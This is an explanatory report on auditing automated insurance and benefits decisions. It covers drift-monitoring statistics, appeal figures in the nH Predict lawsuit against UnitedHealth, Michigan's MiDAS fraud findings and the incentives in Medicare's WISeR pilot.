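Conformal test martingales also use betting, but they compare new cases with old ones instead of testing a particular error rate. For each new case, the software measures how far the model's prediction was from the true answer and ranks that distance among those from earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The software bets that the ranks will be unusually high or low, and raises an alarm if its winnings grow large enough.

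The standard version assumes that the order of the cases carries no information (exchangeability), so it can raise an alarm over a harmless change in the mix of cases. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. A second monitor watches only the inputs and starts this reweighting when they change. If the main monitor raises an alarm but the inputs look normal, the likely cause is a change in the correct answers. If both monitors react, the inputs may have changed too much for reweighting to work.

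On data from a US survey of medical spending, a harmless change triggered an alarm from the standard version but not from the weighted one. The weighted version took an average of 116 cases to raise an alarm after a harmful change, compared with 537 for an earlier method that tracked how often the model's prediction ranges missed the true value.

The method assumes that the weights are accurate and that the relationship between inputs and answers stays the same until the change it is meant to detect. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory by adding a condition called "bag sufficiency", under which a new case may depend on which earlier cases occurred but not on their order. The main monitor also needs the true answer for every case it uses, so an insurer that relied on appeals for those answers would still have to wait for them. An alarm shows that predictions fit new cases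 differently, but not that wrongful denials have passed an acceptable limit.

### When the system changes the outcomes

Some systems alter the outcomes used to judge them. Suppose a hospital model predicts which discharged patients will return within 30 days, and nurses call those it rates as high risk. If the calls prevent some returns, some correct predictions will look like mistakes. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that the hospital must therefore define its monitoring target in causal terms, for instance as what would have happened without the calls.

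Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examined whether a hospital can monitor only untreated patients. The overall error rate in that group is misleading because it changes as doctors come to trust the model and treat more of the patients it flags. Feng and colleagues instead use a CUSUM chart to check whether untreated patients with the same predicted risk still have the same outcomes. The false-alarm guarantee holds under either of two conditions:

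- Among patients with the same prediction and other recorded information, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment.
- Doctors use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias stays constant.

In the second case, suppose 30% of patients with a certain prediction would become seriously ill without treatment, but only 25% of the untreated ones do, because doctors treat the sickest. If the figure for untreated patients later rises to 35% and the gap is still five points, the true risk has risen to 40%. A change in the gap itself would look on the chart like a change in the model's performance. Detection also slows if doctors trust the model so much that few high-risk patients remain untreated.

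When Feng and colleagues applied the chart to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, the chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. A continually retrained version of the model stayed calibrated. Audits of insurance denials avoid this difficulty, because a denial does not change whether the original request met the coverage rules.

### Matching the response to the evidence

An insurer can set several thresholds on the same CUSUM chart and decide in advance what response each will trigger. The responses below are illustrative, and the figures use the standard approximation and assume 100 audits a week.

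| Threshold | Cases until detection | Time between false alarms | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | About 4 weeks | Audit 300 denials a week and look for the affected group |
| 6 | 113 | About 2 years | Have people check the system's denials in that group before they take effect |
| 9 | 180 | About 42 years | Suspend automated denials in the group and have people decide those requests from scratch |

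False alarms at the lowest threshold are frequent but lead only to some extra reviews. Those reviews speed up the next decision, because the 67 further cases needed to reach a total of 6 take about a day and a half instead of nearly five days.

Unusual inputs or disagreement between models should trigger only more auditing. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor, D3M, that uses disagreement to flag harmful changes while ignoring harmless ones, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about the change. Before suspending any automated denials, the insurer should confirm the problem on a new sample of denials from the suspected group. If it suspended them only for the faulty code, people would have to decide about 120 requests a week, compared with 2,000 if it suspended all automated denials.

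The thresholds should also reflect the harm a mistake can cause. An emergency department has good reason to add a nurse's check after weak evidence of undertriage, since a missed emergency can be fatal. A help desk can usually wait for stronger evidence before it stops routing tickets automatically. Solozobov proposes similar levels for a score of how adequate the available evidence is, with closer monitoring below 0.8 and stronger measures, such as a fallback system, below 0.5. Solozobov did not test which response suits which score and leaves that choice to each operator.

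The right response also depends on what has changed. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitored models that predict which US mortgages borrowers will repay early. One monitor checked whether the overall level of early repayment matched the predictions. If it no longer does, the model needs recalibration. Another monitor checked whether the link between scores and repayment had become too weak, which calls for a review of the model.

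Xu followed two models from January 2016, one retrained every year and the other left unchanged. The level monitor passed its threshold for both in January 2018, but the test for a weak link never passed its threshold for either. A separate rule for detecting any change in the link flagged a weakening in the unchanged model in April 2018. For the retrained model, Xu found that random variation and changes in the mix of loans could account for about 78% of the monthly variance in AUROC between 2004 and 2015. A bank that reviewed its model after every poor month would often have been reacting to random variation or a change in the mix of loans.

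## What appeals reveal about wrongly denied insurance claims

Outsiders can seldom see an insurer's own audits, so patients, journalists and courts usually judge its denials by the appeals. But an appeal is only a proxy label for a wrongful denial, and most denials are never appealed. The best-known dispute over appeal figures is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a federal lawsuit in Minnesota about a prediction tool called nH Predict.

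### What nH Predict does

nH Predict concerns post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that patients receive after a hospital stay. Its developer, naviHealth, began managing such care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019 and became part of UnitedHealth in 2020. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then estimates how long the patient will need care and when they should go home.

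The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth uses those estimates in place of doctors' judgement when deciding coverage. They say, citing reporting by the news outlet STAT, that it set staff a target of keeping stays in skilled nursing facilities within 1% of the predicted number of days. They also say it disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions. UnitedHealth denies these allegations.

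In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company describes this procedure for a patient already in a nursing facility:

1. nH Predict estimates the length of stay, along with the patient's likely progress, need for therapy and need for help at home.
2. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing whether the patient still qualifies.
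3. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a physician.
4. The physician applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient, without relying on nH Predict.

naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators, who may approve care but not deny it. Only its roughly 122 physicians may issue a denial. A company spokesperson told the trade publication Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

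Even if this account is accurate, the tool could influence denials. An estimate that is too short may lead a coordinator to schedule a review too early, which gives a physician another chance to end coverage by mistake. An auditor would have to compare similar patients reviewed at different times to measure that effect.

Comparing predicted stays with actual ones would not show whether the tool is accurate. If coverage ends on the predicted day, patients who cannot afford to pay will leave then, and the prediction will appear correct. The alleged 1% target for staff would also bring actual stays closer to the predictions, though it makes sense only as an average over many patients, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Medicare bases coverage on different criteria, including whether the patient needs daily skilled care that only a facility can practically provide.

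### The "90% error rate"

Gene Lokken, the first named plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from July 1 to July 20, then stopped. His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure first appeared in the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which alleged "upon information and belief" that patients win more than 90% of appeals. The phrase means that the plaintiffs believe this but do not yet claim to have direct proof. The complaint also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a status report by a critic of the industry, explains that the 90% is a share of challenged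 denials.

The share of appealed denials that are reversed can differ from the share of all denials that are wrong. The plaintiffs' figures imply that 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The wrongful share of all denials could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if every uncontested denial was right, to 99.98%, if only the 20 upheld on appeal were right. These worst-case bounds, described earlier, assume that every appeal was decided correctly.

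Neither figure clearly applies to nH Predict. The 0.2% comes from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, which covers a different market, plans sold on HealthCare.gov. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) states that the 90% appears to relate to Medicare Advantage insurers in general. The plaintiffs later added that more than 80% of prior authorization denials are reversed on appeal, citing a senator's statement at a hearing. UnitedHealth denies that this is true of its own denials but gives no figure for them in that reply.

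KFF has better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7%. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. That is roughly 380,000 reversals and 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

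| Source of the figures | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed | Lowest possible wrongful share | Highest possible wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' allegations | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |

The higher appeal rate raises the lower bound considerably but barely changes the upper bound, because nearly nine in ten denials still have no label. The 2024 counts also leave out requests that someone withdrew or the insurer dismissed, as Becker's notes in *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024*. If doctors withdraw valid requests after an insurer objects, those patients are not counted among the denials.

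Reversal rates also vary between markets. KFF found that insurers on the federal marketplace upheld their decision in 66% of appeals in 2024, so they reversed only about a third. These insurers attributed only 5% of their in-network claim denials to a lack of medical necessity and 25% to administrative reasons, so their appeals concern different disputes from those in Medicare Advantage. The lower reversal rate therefore does not show that marketplace denials are more accurate.

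### Why a reversal may not mean an error

Appeal results are hard to interpret, even in the plaintiffs' own cases. UnitedHealth ended Glennette Kell's coverage in September 2023, two weeks after she entered a nursing facility with a badly injured leg. An independent reviewer restored it on September 27. UnitedHealth issued further denials, and on October 10 the same reviewer decided that she no longer needed skilled care. Both decisions could be right, because a patient's condition changes. One patient may account for several denials, so an auditor has to judge each one by the patient's condition on the date coverage ended.

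A hospital case worker filed an appeal for Darlene Buckner, and she won it in a day. Carol Clemens and Frank Perry lost their appeals and later fell at home. Their falls may be serious evidence of harm, but they do not prove that the denials broke Medicare's rules, since some patients who no longer need daily skilled care also fall.

The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when a case reaches a federal administrative judge, so that no patient can take it further. UnitedHealth denies this. If it is true, the 90% figure is a weaker measure of error, because some reversals reflect a decision not to contest the case rather than a finding that the patient qualified.

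Other reversals depend on documents, such as a therapist's notes, that the insurer did not have when it denied the request. An operator should record these cases separately. If they are common for one kind of request, the fault is probably in how the insurer collects documents, which retraining the model would not fix.

### What the lawsuit can settle

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two survived, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. Both depend on UnitedHealth's coverage documents, in which the company told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. The court therefore has to decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, which does not depend on how often the tool's predictions were right.

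UnitedHealth asked the court to first consider whether the company had used nH Predict in place of physicians, but the court refused to split the case. On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on which evidence UnitedHealth must hand over (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
|---|---|---|
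| The tool | Documents on its design, goals and use, and on whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records of coordinators and physicians who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Individual decisions | Names and contact details of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members | The same details for every member |
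| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's documents about nH Predict, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Money | Projected savings on post-acute care from buying naviHealth | The company's overall value and profits |

The staff records could help establish whether the 1% target existed and whether anyone enforced it. Without the tool's data and rules, though, the plaintiffs' experts cannot rerun its predictions. UnitedHealth has agreed to provide claims data and a sample of administrative records for the proposed class. If the sample is random and contains enough medical detail, independent doctors could decide those cases again to estimate an error rate. The surviving claims do not require either side to arrange this.

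The plaintiffs may not need an error rate even to calculate damages. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) describes one measure of loss as the extra premium members paid for a service they did not receive. This measure would apply to members whether or not their own denials were wrongful.

The court has not ruled on the tool's accuracy, and in early December 2026 the parties were still gathering evidence. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other members. UnitedHealth has until March 4, 2027 to oppose this. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, more than four years after it began.

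### An audit of randomly drawn denials

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services took a more direct approach in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care* (2022). The auditors drew a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers during June 1–7, 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case file, and physicians examined the medical records in a subset.

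Reviewers found that 13% of the prior authorization denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Among payment denials, 18% were for claims that met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's billing rules. If the 250 cases were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 13% figure would be about 9% to 18%.

An error rate of 13% is compatible with a reversal rate of about 80% because the reversal rate covers only the denials that people appeal. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 denials if 80% of appeals succeeded and each success corrected a wrongful denial. It is only an illustration because it combines figures from different sets of insurers.

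| | Denials | Wrongful | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 75 | 60 | 80% |
| Not appealed | 925 | 70 | 7.6% |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |

In this example, an appealed denial is about ten times as likely to be wrongful as one that isn't appealed. That is plausible if doctors mostly appeal when they have a strong case. But 70 of the 130 wrongful denials are never appealed, so an insurer that fixed only the errors found through appeals would miss them.

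New documents could also explain part of the difference. If half of the 60 reversals depended on evidence that the insurer had not seen, only 30 of the appealed denials were wrong based on the original file. The audit's 13% would then imply 100 wrongful denials among the 925 that nobody appealed, or 10.8%. Appeal totals would be the same in both situations.

The auditors also learned why the denials were wrong. Some insurers had applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules did not contain, such as requiring an X-ray before more advanced imaging. Others had asked for more documents when the records on file were already sufficient. Many of the wrongful payment denials happened because someone overlooked a document or because the insurer had not programmed or updated its software correctly.

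The audit was too small to find a systematic error at any one insurer. If the 250 denials were spread evenly, each insurer would have about 17, of which only two or three would be wrongful. The audit also provides no evidence about nH Predict at UnitedHealth, because the week it covered ended more than three weeks before naviHealth began managing the company's post-acute care.

### Denial rates before and after automation

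*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, looked at the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. One of them, UnitedHealthcare, denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. The company expanded its use of automation over the same period. UnitedHealthcare responded that the report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored federal criteria that call for closer scrutiny of post-acute care.

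From 2020 to 2022, denials rose by 118 per 1,000 requests. An increase that large should trigger an audit, but it does not establish how many denials were wrongful. If the coverage rules and the mix of requests had stayed the same, wrongful approvals in 2020 and wrongful denials in 2022 would have to add up to at least 118 per 1,000. The earlier decisions could have been too lenient, the later ones too strict, or both. But the mix of patients probably did change, because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted hospital and nursing care in 2020.

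It is also difficult to attribute the rise to nH Predict. naviHealth took over the reviews in July 2019, so staff and procedures changed when the tool was introduced, and the tool was already in use in 2020. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth does not use it for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, which also provide post-acute care. If that is correct, denial rates for those facilities would be more informative than the overall rate, because an equally sharp rise there would mean that the tool could not be the main cause.

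A high denial rate can reflect the mix of requests rather than wrongful denials. KFF reports that traditional Medicare, which the government runs, denied 22.9% of its prior authorization requests in 2024, about three times the Medicare Advantage rate. But traditional Medicare required approval for only a few services, so its mix of requests was very different from Medicare Advantage's.

### The suits against Cigna and Humana

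Cigna faces a lawsuit in California over PxDx, a system that checks whether the procedure on a claim matches an approved diagnosis. The plaintiffs allege that it let Cigna's doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

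Cigna says PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also says the tool does not deny anyone care because it runs after treatment, but a patient may still have to pay the bill. An auditor should look for errors in much the same way whether or not the tool uses AI. If the system compares only codes, every claim with the same pair of codes gets the same result, so one diagnosis missing from the approved list would cause the same mistake each time. The number of seconds doctors spent on each claim shows that they could hardly have read the files, but not which denials were wrong. To find those, an auditor could group the denials by code pair and review a few from each group.

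Patients sued Humana in Kentucky in December 2023, alleging that it, like UnitedHealth, used nH Predict to cut off post-acute care. Humana has replied that it keeps a "human in the loop" whenever it uses AI, and that only physicians decide to deny coverage.

Both replies, like UnitedHealth's, describe who signs a denial. A physician's signature would be strong evidence of an independent check if physicians often disagreed with the tool or the coordinator. An insurer could measure that independence by hiding the prediction from physicians in a random sample of cases, then comparing their decisions with those on similar cases where they could see it.

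### What insurers now have to publish

A federal rule from 2024 requires Medicare Advantage insurers, Medicaid managed care plans and insurers on the federal marketplace to publish figures on prior authorization every year. The first set, covering 2025, was due by March 31, 2026. Each report must list the services that require approval and give, among other figures:

- the percentages of standard and urgent requests that the insurer approved and denied
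- the percentage of standard requests that it approved after an appeal
- the average and median time it took to decide.

KFF found that insurers denied at least one in eight standard requests across the three markets in 2025, and denial rates varied widely between companies. The 2024 Medicare Advantage rate of 7.7% also includes urgent requests and comes from a different dataset, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that Medicare Advantage denials rose.

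The rule lets insurers combine all services into one percentage, which can hide an error confined to one group. Suppose post-acute care makes up 2% of an insurer's requests, and its denial rate there rises from 10.9% to 22.7%, as UnitedHealthcare's did. The overall denial rate would rise by only 0.24 percentage points.

Some errors would not affect the published denial rate. When the invented insurer changed its coverage rule but didn't update its system, wrongful denials under one procedure code rose from 12 to 90 a week while total denials stayed the same. The example assumes that patients successfully appeal 80% of wrongful denials and that they also appeal about 2% of correct denials, without success.

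| Published or calculable figure | Before the rule changed | After the rule changed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 20% | 20% |
| Requests approved after an appeal | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 70% | 80% |

Only the appeal figures change, and they would change in the same way if doctors began sending better documents. They do not identify the procedure code. If the fault began on January 1, 2026, the first annual figures to include it would not be due until March 31, 2027, after about 5,000 additional wrongful denials.

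Publishing the number of denials, appeals and reversals for each service would make such a fault much easier to notice. Medicare Advantage insurers already report appeal results to the government, but only as totals for each contract, which usually covers several plans, according to CSG Actuarial's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*. For rarely used services, several months of data would need to be combined to protect patients' privacy and keep chance from dominating the rates.

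Hospitals may be able to find some faults sooner. Since January 2026, the same federal rule has required insurers to give the doctor a specific reason for each denial. A hospital that pooled its denial letters could see, for example, that an insurer had begun refusing one procedure, citing a physiotherapy requirement that the insurer had already dropped.

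## Independent review of public claims systems: MiDAS and WISeR

A government can check an automated claims system after people have been harmed or from its first day of use. Michigan examined MiDAS, its software for detecting unemployment fraud, only after using it to wrongly accuse tens of thousands of people. WISeR, a Medicare pilot that began in January 2026, requires a clinician to review every denial, and its rules have provided for audits from the start.

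### Fraud findings from unanswered questionnaires

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared what unemployed people reported with records from employers and other sources, and treated differences as possible fraud. According to lawsuits by people it flagged, one rule spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over all 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in six weeks, lost the job, and correctly reported no income for the other seven. The rule would assign $500 to every week, so the seven correct reports would look false. The same error could affect anyone who worked for only part of a quarter.

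The software then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information. Those who did not answer within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. Many never saw the questions, because the agency sent them to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking. It often sent the finding to the same places, and people had 30 days to appeal. The state demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state began collecting, after the appeal deadline had passed.

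People who did not know about a finding could not contest it, so appeals could not show how often the software was wrong. An agency that counted uncontested findings as correct would have seen little cause for concern.

A small audit would have exposed the problem. The agency issued roughly 400 automatic findings a week and later reversed about 85% of them. If reviewers had checked 20 random findings, they could have expected about 17 to be wrong. The chance of fewer than ten being wrong would have been below one in 20,000.

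### What Michigan's review found

The agency stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It reviewed a first batch of 22,427 findings and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. By August 2017 it had reviewed the fraud findings from the whole period, including those that involved staff.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
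| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The first batch had a higher error rate than the automatic findings as a whole, so applying its rate to all 40,195 would have overestimated the number of errors by about 3,400. An agency that wants an early estimate should randomly select the first cases it reviews.

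Of the findings that involved staff, 44% were also wrong. This rate was lower than for fully automatic findings, but that does not prove that staff caught errors, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. A review limited to fully automatic findings would have missed about 9,900 wrongful accusations.

A reversal also did not always mean that the person had been entitled to every payment. Someone can be overpaid because of an honest mistake, so a reviewer has to decide separately whether there was an overpayment and whether there was fraud.

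By August 2017, the agency had returned about $21 million. Compensation for other harm took much longer. Claimants had sued in September 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, and the state argued that they could not claim damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could, because they alleged a violation of their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, nine years after it started using MiDAS.

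### How to reopen old decisions

An agency that discovers a fault like this could proceed as follows:

1. Suspend collection in every case that may be affected, so that the harm does not grow during the review.
2. Choose cases by how the system decided them. Reviewing only the cases of people who complain would leave out everyone who never received a notice.
3. Decide each case again from the evidence. Reviewers should not see the original finding, and they should not treat an unanswered letter as proof of fraud.
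4. Notify people by a different route from the one that failed, and record whether each notice arrived.
5. Repay benefits, penalties, interest and seized refunds without requiring an application.

Individual review is slow. Michigan's took about two years, and people whose findings were wrong had to wait for a reviewer to reach their case. The agency could instead have cancelled all 40,195 automatic findings at once and reopened the most suspicious ones later. By its own figures, that would have cancelled about 34,200 wrong findings and about 6,000 valid ones. A random sample can show which approach makes more sense by estimating the share of findings that are wrong. If only 5% were wrong, individual review would be easier to defend.

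### How WISeR reaches a decision

WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, applies to traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, considers these services vulnerable to waste or fraud. In each state, one technology company reviews requests for them.

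CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A doctor asks for approval before the treatment, or treats the patient first and sends Medicare the bill. In the second case, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and the doctor has 45 days to supply records.
2. The company uses software and clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. It should normally decide within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.
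3. If the request meets the rules, the company issues a provisional affirmation, which is valid for 120 days.
4. If it does not, the company issues a non-affirmation, which is in effect an advance denial. A clinician must first review the request and confirm that it fails the rules.
5. The doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician.

The company may also dismiss a request without judging its medical merits, for instance because the patient's Medicare number is missing. An overseer should count dismissals separately, since they provide no evidence about how well the company applies the coverage rules.

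Clinicians do not have to review approvals under WISeR, and CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes automatic approval, wherever possible, as a goal. Human review therefore protects patients against wrongful denials but does not catch wrongful approvals. The value of that review also depends on how independently the clinicians judge each case, as with the insurers' physicians described earlier.

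A doctor cannot appeal a non-affirmation directly. The doctor must first warn the patient that Medicare is not expected to pay, then provide the treatment, submit a claim and have Medicare deny it. If the patient decides not to go ahead, there is no claim to appeal. Appeal results will therefore leave out patients who gave up treatment because of a non-affirmation.

### Pay for denials that stand

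The companies that usually process traditional Medicare claims receive the cost of their reviews. WISeR's contractors earn a share of the spending their denials are assumed to prevent. For a denied request, the formula is:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare spends when a patient receives the service in that area. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary before the pilot. For a claim reviewed after treatment, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount Medicare would have paid.

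CMS calculates the quality multiplier from the percentage of available points a contractor earns. The table uses a hypothetical service with a benchmark of $2,000 and a discount of 3%.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment for one denial |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $485.00 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $460.75 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $436.50 |

CMS audits whether a contractor's decisions match the coverage rules, and the result counts toward this score along with other measures such as timeliness. A contractor can lose up to 15% of the available points without losing any pay. Even the worst score cuts its pay by only 10%, which it could recover by issuing 11% more denials that nobody overturns. The formula alone is therefore a weak deterrent to wrongful denials.

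CMS has stronger penalties. Under its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, it may withhold payment, demand a corrective action plan or remove a contractor from the program for poor performance, including inaccurate decisions. CMS also argues that the pay rules discourage careless denials, because a contractor gets one payment per patient and service, however often a doctor resubmits the request, and must cover the cost of every review.

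The contractor also loses its payment if it approves the request on a resubmission within 120 days, or if a later appeal succeeds. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before calculating the final payment, and recovers money if an appeal succeeds after that. These rules allow for labels that arrive late, but they do not help when a label never arrives. If a patient gives up after a wrongful denial, the contractor keeps the $485 unless an audit finds the error and CMS acts on it. The pay formula counts a denial as correct if nobody has overturned it, much as Michigan counted uncontested fraud findings as correct.

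The exemption program is another reason to audit denials. A doctor or supplier that submits at least ten requests and has 90% of them approved can become exempt from routine review, and contractors then earn nothing on its new requests. A contractor that denies too many valid requests would keep more doctors and suppliers under review. CMS's auditors would need to check whether any contractor does this.

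### When a reversal means a missing document

As with the appeals discussed earlier, a reversal on resubmission may mean only that the first request lacked a document, such as notes on earlier treatment. The participant guide allows a non-affirmation when a request contains technical errors or too little information.

The document may also have been sent but lost. CGS, Ohio's regular Medicare contractor, warns doctors on its page *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* that records sent with the wrong cover sheet may not reach the right file. Medicare may then deny the claim because it has no records. In slides for Ohio hospitals, Innovaccer, which reviews WISeR requests in the state, reported large amounts of returned mail and said it no longer accepts medical records by post. When records are lost, the reviewer may have judged the incomplete file correctly even though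 the patient's denial was wrong.

An auditor can distinguish these cases by comparing the file at the time of each decision.

| What changed between the two decisions | Likely explanation | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor supplied a new document | The first request was incomplete | Instructions to doctors |
| The contractor found a document it already had | The contractor mishandled the file | The contractor's intake of records |
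| Nothing in the file | One of the two decisions was wrong | Reviewers' training, or the software's rules |
| The doctor explained the case by telephone | The file was unclear, or the reviewer misread it | Depends on what the original notes said |

The reversal rate combines all four rows, so a contractor with poor instructions and accurate reviewers could have the same rate as one with clear instructions and inaccurate reviewers.

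### What the released records show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot and published roughly the first 1,000 pages in September 2026. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) argues that these records reveal widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. A second release of more than 800 pages in October included letters from CMS to four of the six contractors. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, Hanson (2026) describes the letters and the replies.

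| Contractor and state | What CMS wrote | Contractor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | On February 6, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | By February 27, it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | It had joined late; the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review; it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
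| Virtix Health, Washington | On March 17, CMS cited blank or incomplete letters and denial patterns that raised questions | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal missed its January 5 opening date and then an extended deadline of February 5 | No written reply in the release |

Missing letters also leave gaps in the evidence about accuracy, because a doctor who does not know that a contractor has denied a request cannot correct and resubmit it. The delays in Arizona resemble Michigan's undelivered notices in that respect, although CMS noticed the delays within two months. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that CMS also required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour deadline for decisions.

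EFF reports from the first release that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. These denial counts are a good reason for an audit, but they do not establish an error rate, because CMS chose services it believed doctors often provide unnecessarily, and some denials probably concerned incomplete requests.

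Approval rates can be just as misleading. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Approvals under such a policy don't show whether the requests met Medicare's rules. Anyone comparing Ohio's denial rate with another state's would need to know when the policy ended.

The records include complaints from Ohio doctors about patients in severe pain who were waiting for procedures. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive in about two. These accounts are evidence that delays affected patients, but not of how common serious harm was. The doctors who returned the Ohio form may have had worse experiences than others. Hanson notes that CMS's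 letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care, or what happened to individual patients.

To find that out, an auditor would need to link each request to the patient's later treatment and health. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the pilot. CMS says that its audits, clinician reviews and appeal rights protect patients, and that the pilot spares them unnecessary and sometimes harmful procedures. Outsiders could assess that claim if CMS published the audit results, the number of cases and how it selected them.

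### Fewer procedures, and no record of why

The first study of the pilot's effect on care appeared in *JAMA* on October 26, 2026. Neprash and Barnett compared the six pilot states with other states over the first six months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports their finding that epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, relative to the other states. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly, so a general decline in medical care is an unlikely explanation.

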